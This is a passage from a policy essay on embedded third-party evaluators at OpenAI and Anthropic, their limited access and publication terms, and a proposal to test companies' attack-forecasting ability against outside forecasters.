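*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". All four assessments therefore cover what OpenAI's models do inside the company, not what customers do with them. METR's work on monitors comes closest to the test described here. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors once, and similar staff could plant fraudsters.

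The pilots are also too short to show how most alarms turn out. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. Even a four-month pilot that started on the day OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge account would have finished by the end of October 2025, more than three months before the shooting.

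OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, though it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm it. If an assessor working under these terms had heard in June 2025 that some reviewers wanted to call the police, the public might have learned only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

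Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. For verifying a lead time, the logs matter more than the messages, because the logs would show that ten days passed between an alarm and a warning, even if the messages were needed to explain the delay.

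The companies also choose and sometimes pay their assessors. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is a reasonable protection against leaks, but someone has to compare two companies' lists to estimate the overlap. METR now works with both companies, so it might be able to make that comparison if separate teams passed coded lists to a third person.

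### Predictions that anyone can score

An outsider can check public predictions without inside access. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* through Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

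The predictions are dated, and wrong ones can't be quietly dropped. An outsider can check them without reading strangers' conversations, and publishing them does not stop the attack they describe the way a ban can. But they concern how an attack might happen, so even nine correct predictions would not show that anyone could have given a week's warning of it.

All nine predictions will be checked against the same event, so they are closer to one test than to nine. If the attackers use an open model, for instance, several predictions may come true together. Someone also has to decide, preferably before any attack happens, what counts as "major" and what counts as "enabled" by AI. The score also needs a baseline. If informed people who had never seen the paper would have got seven right, nine correct predictions add only two.

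An AI company could enter the same kind of public test. Each month, the company and a group of outside forecasters would give probabilities for a figure that neither controls, such as the number of breaches a national regulator will report the next month. The forecasters would see only public data, while the company could also use everything its monitors had picked up. If the company's forecasts were no better after a year or two, monitoring its users would be adding little to its ability to predict attacks in general, though it might still catch individual attackers early. If the company's forecasts were clearly better, outsiders would have evidence that it can predict attacks, without needing access to its logs.
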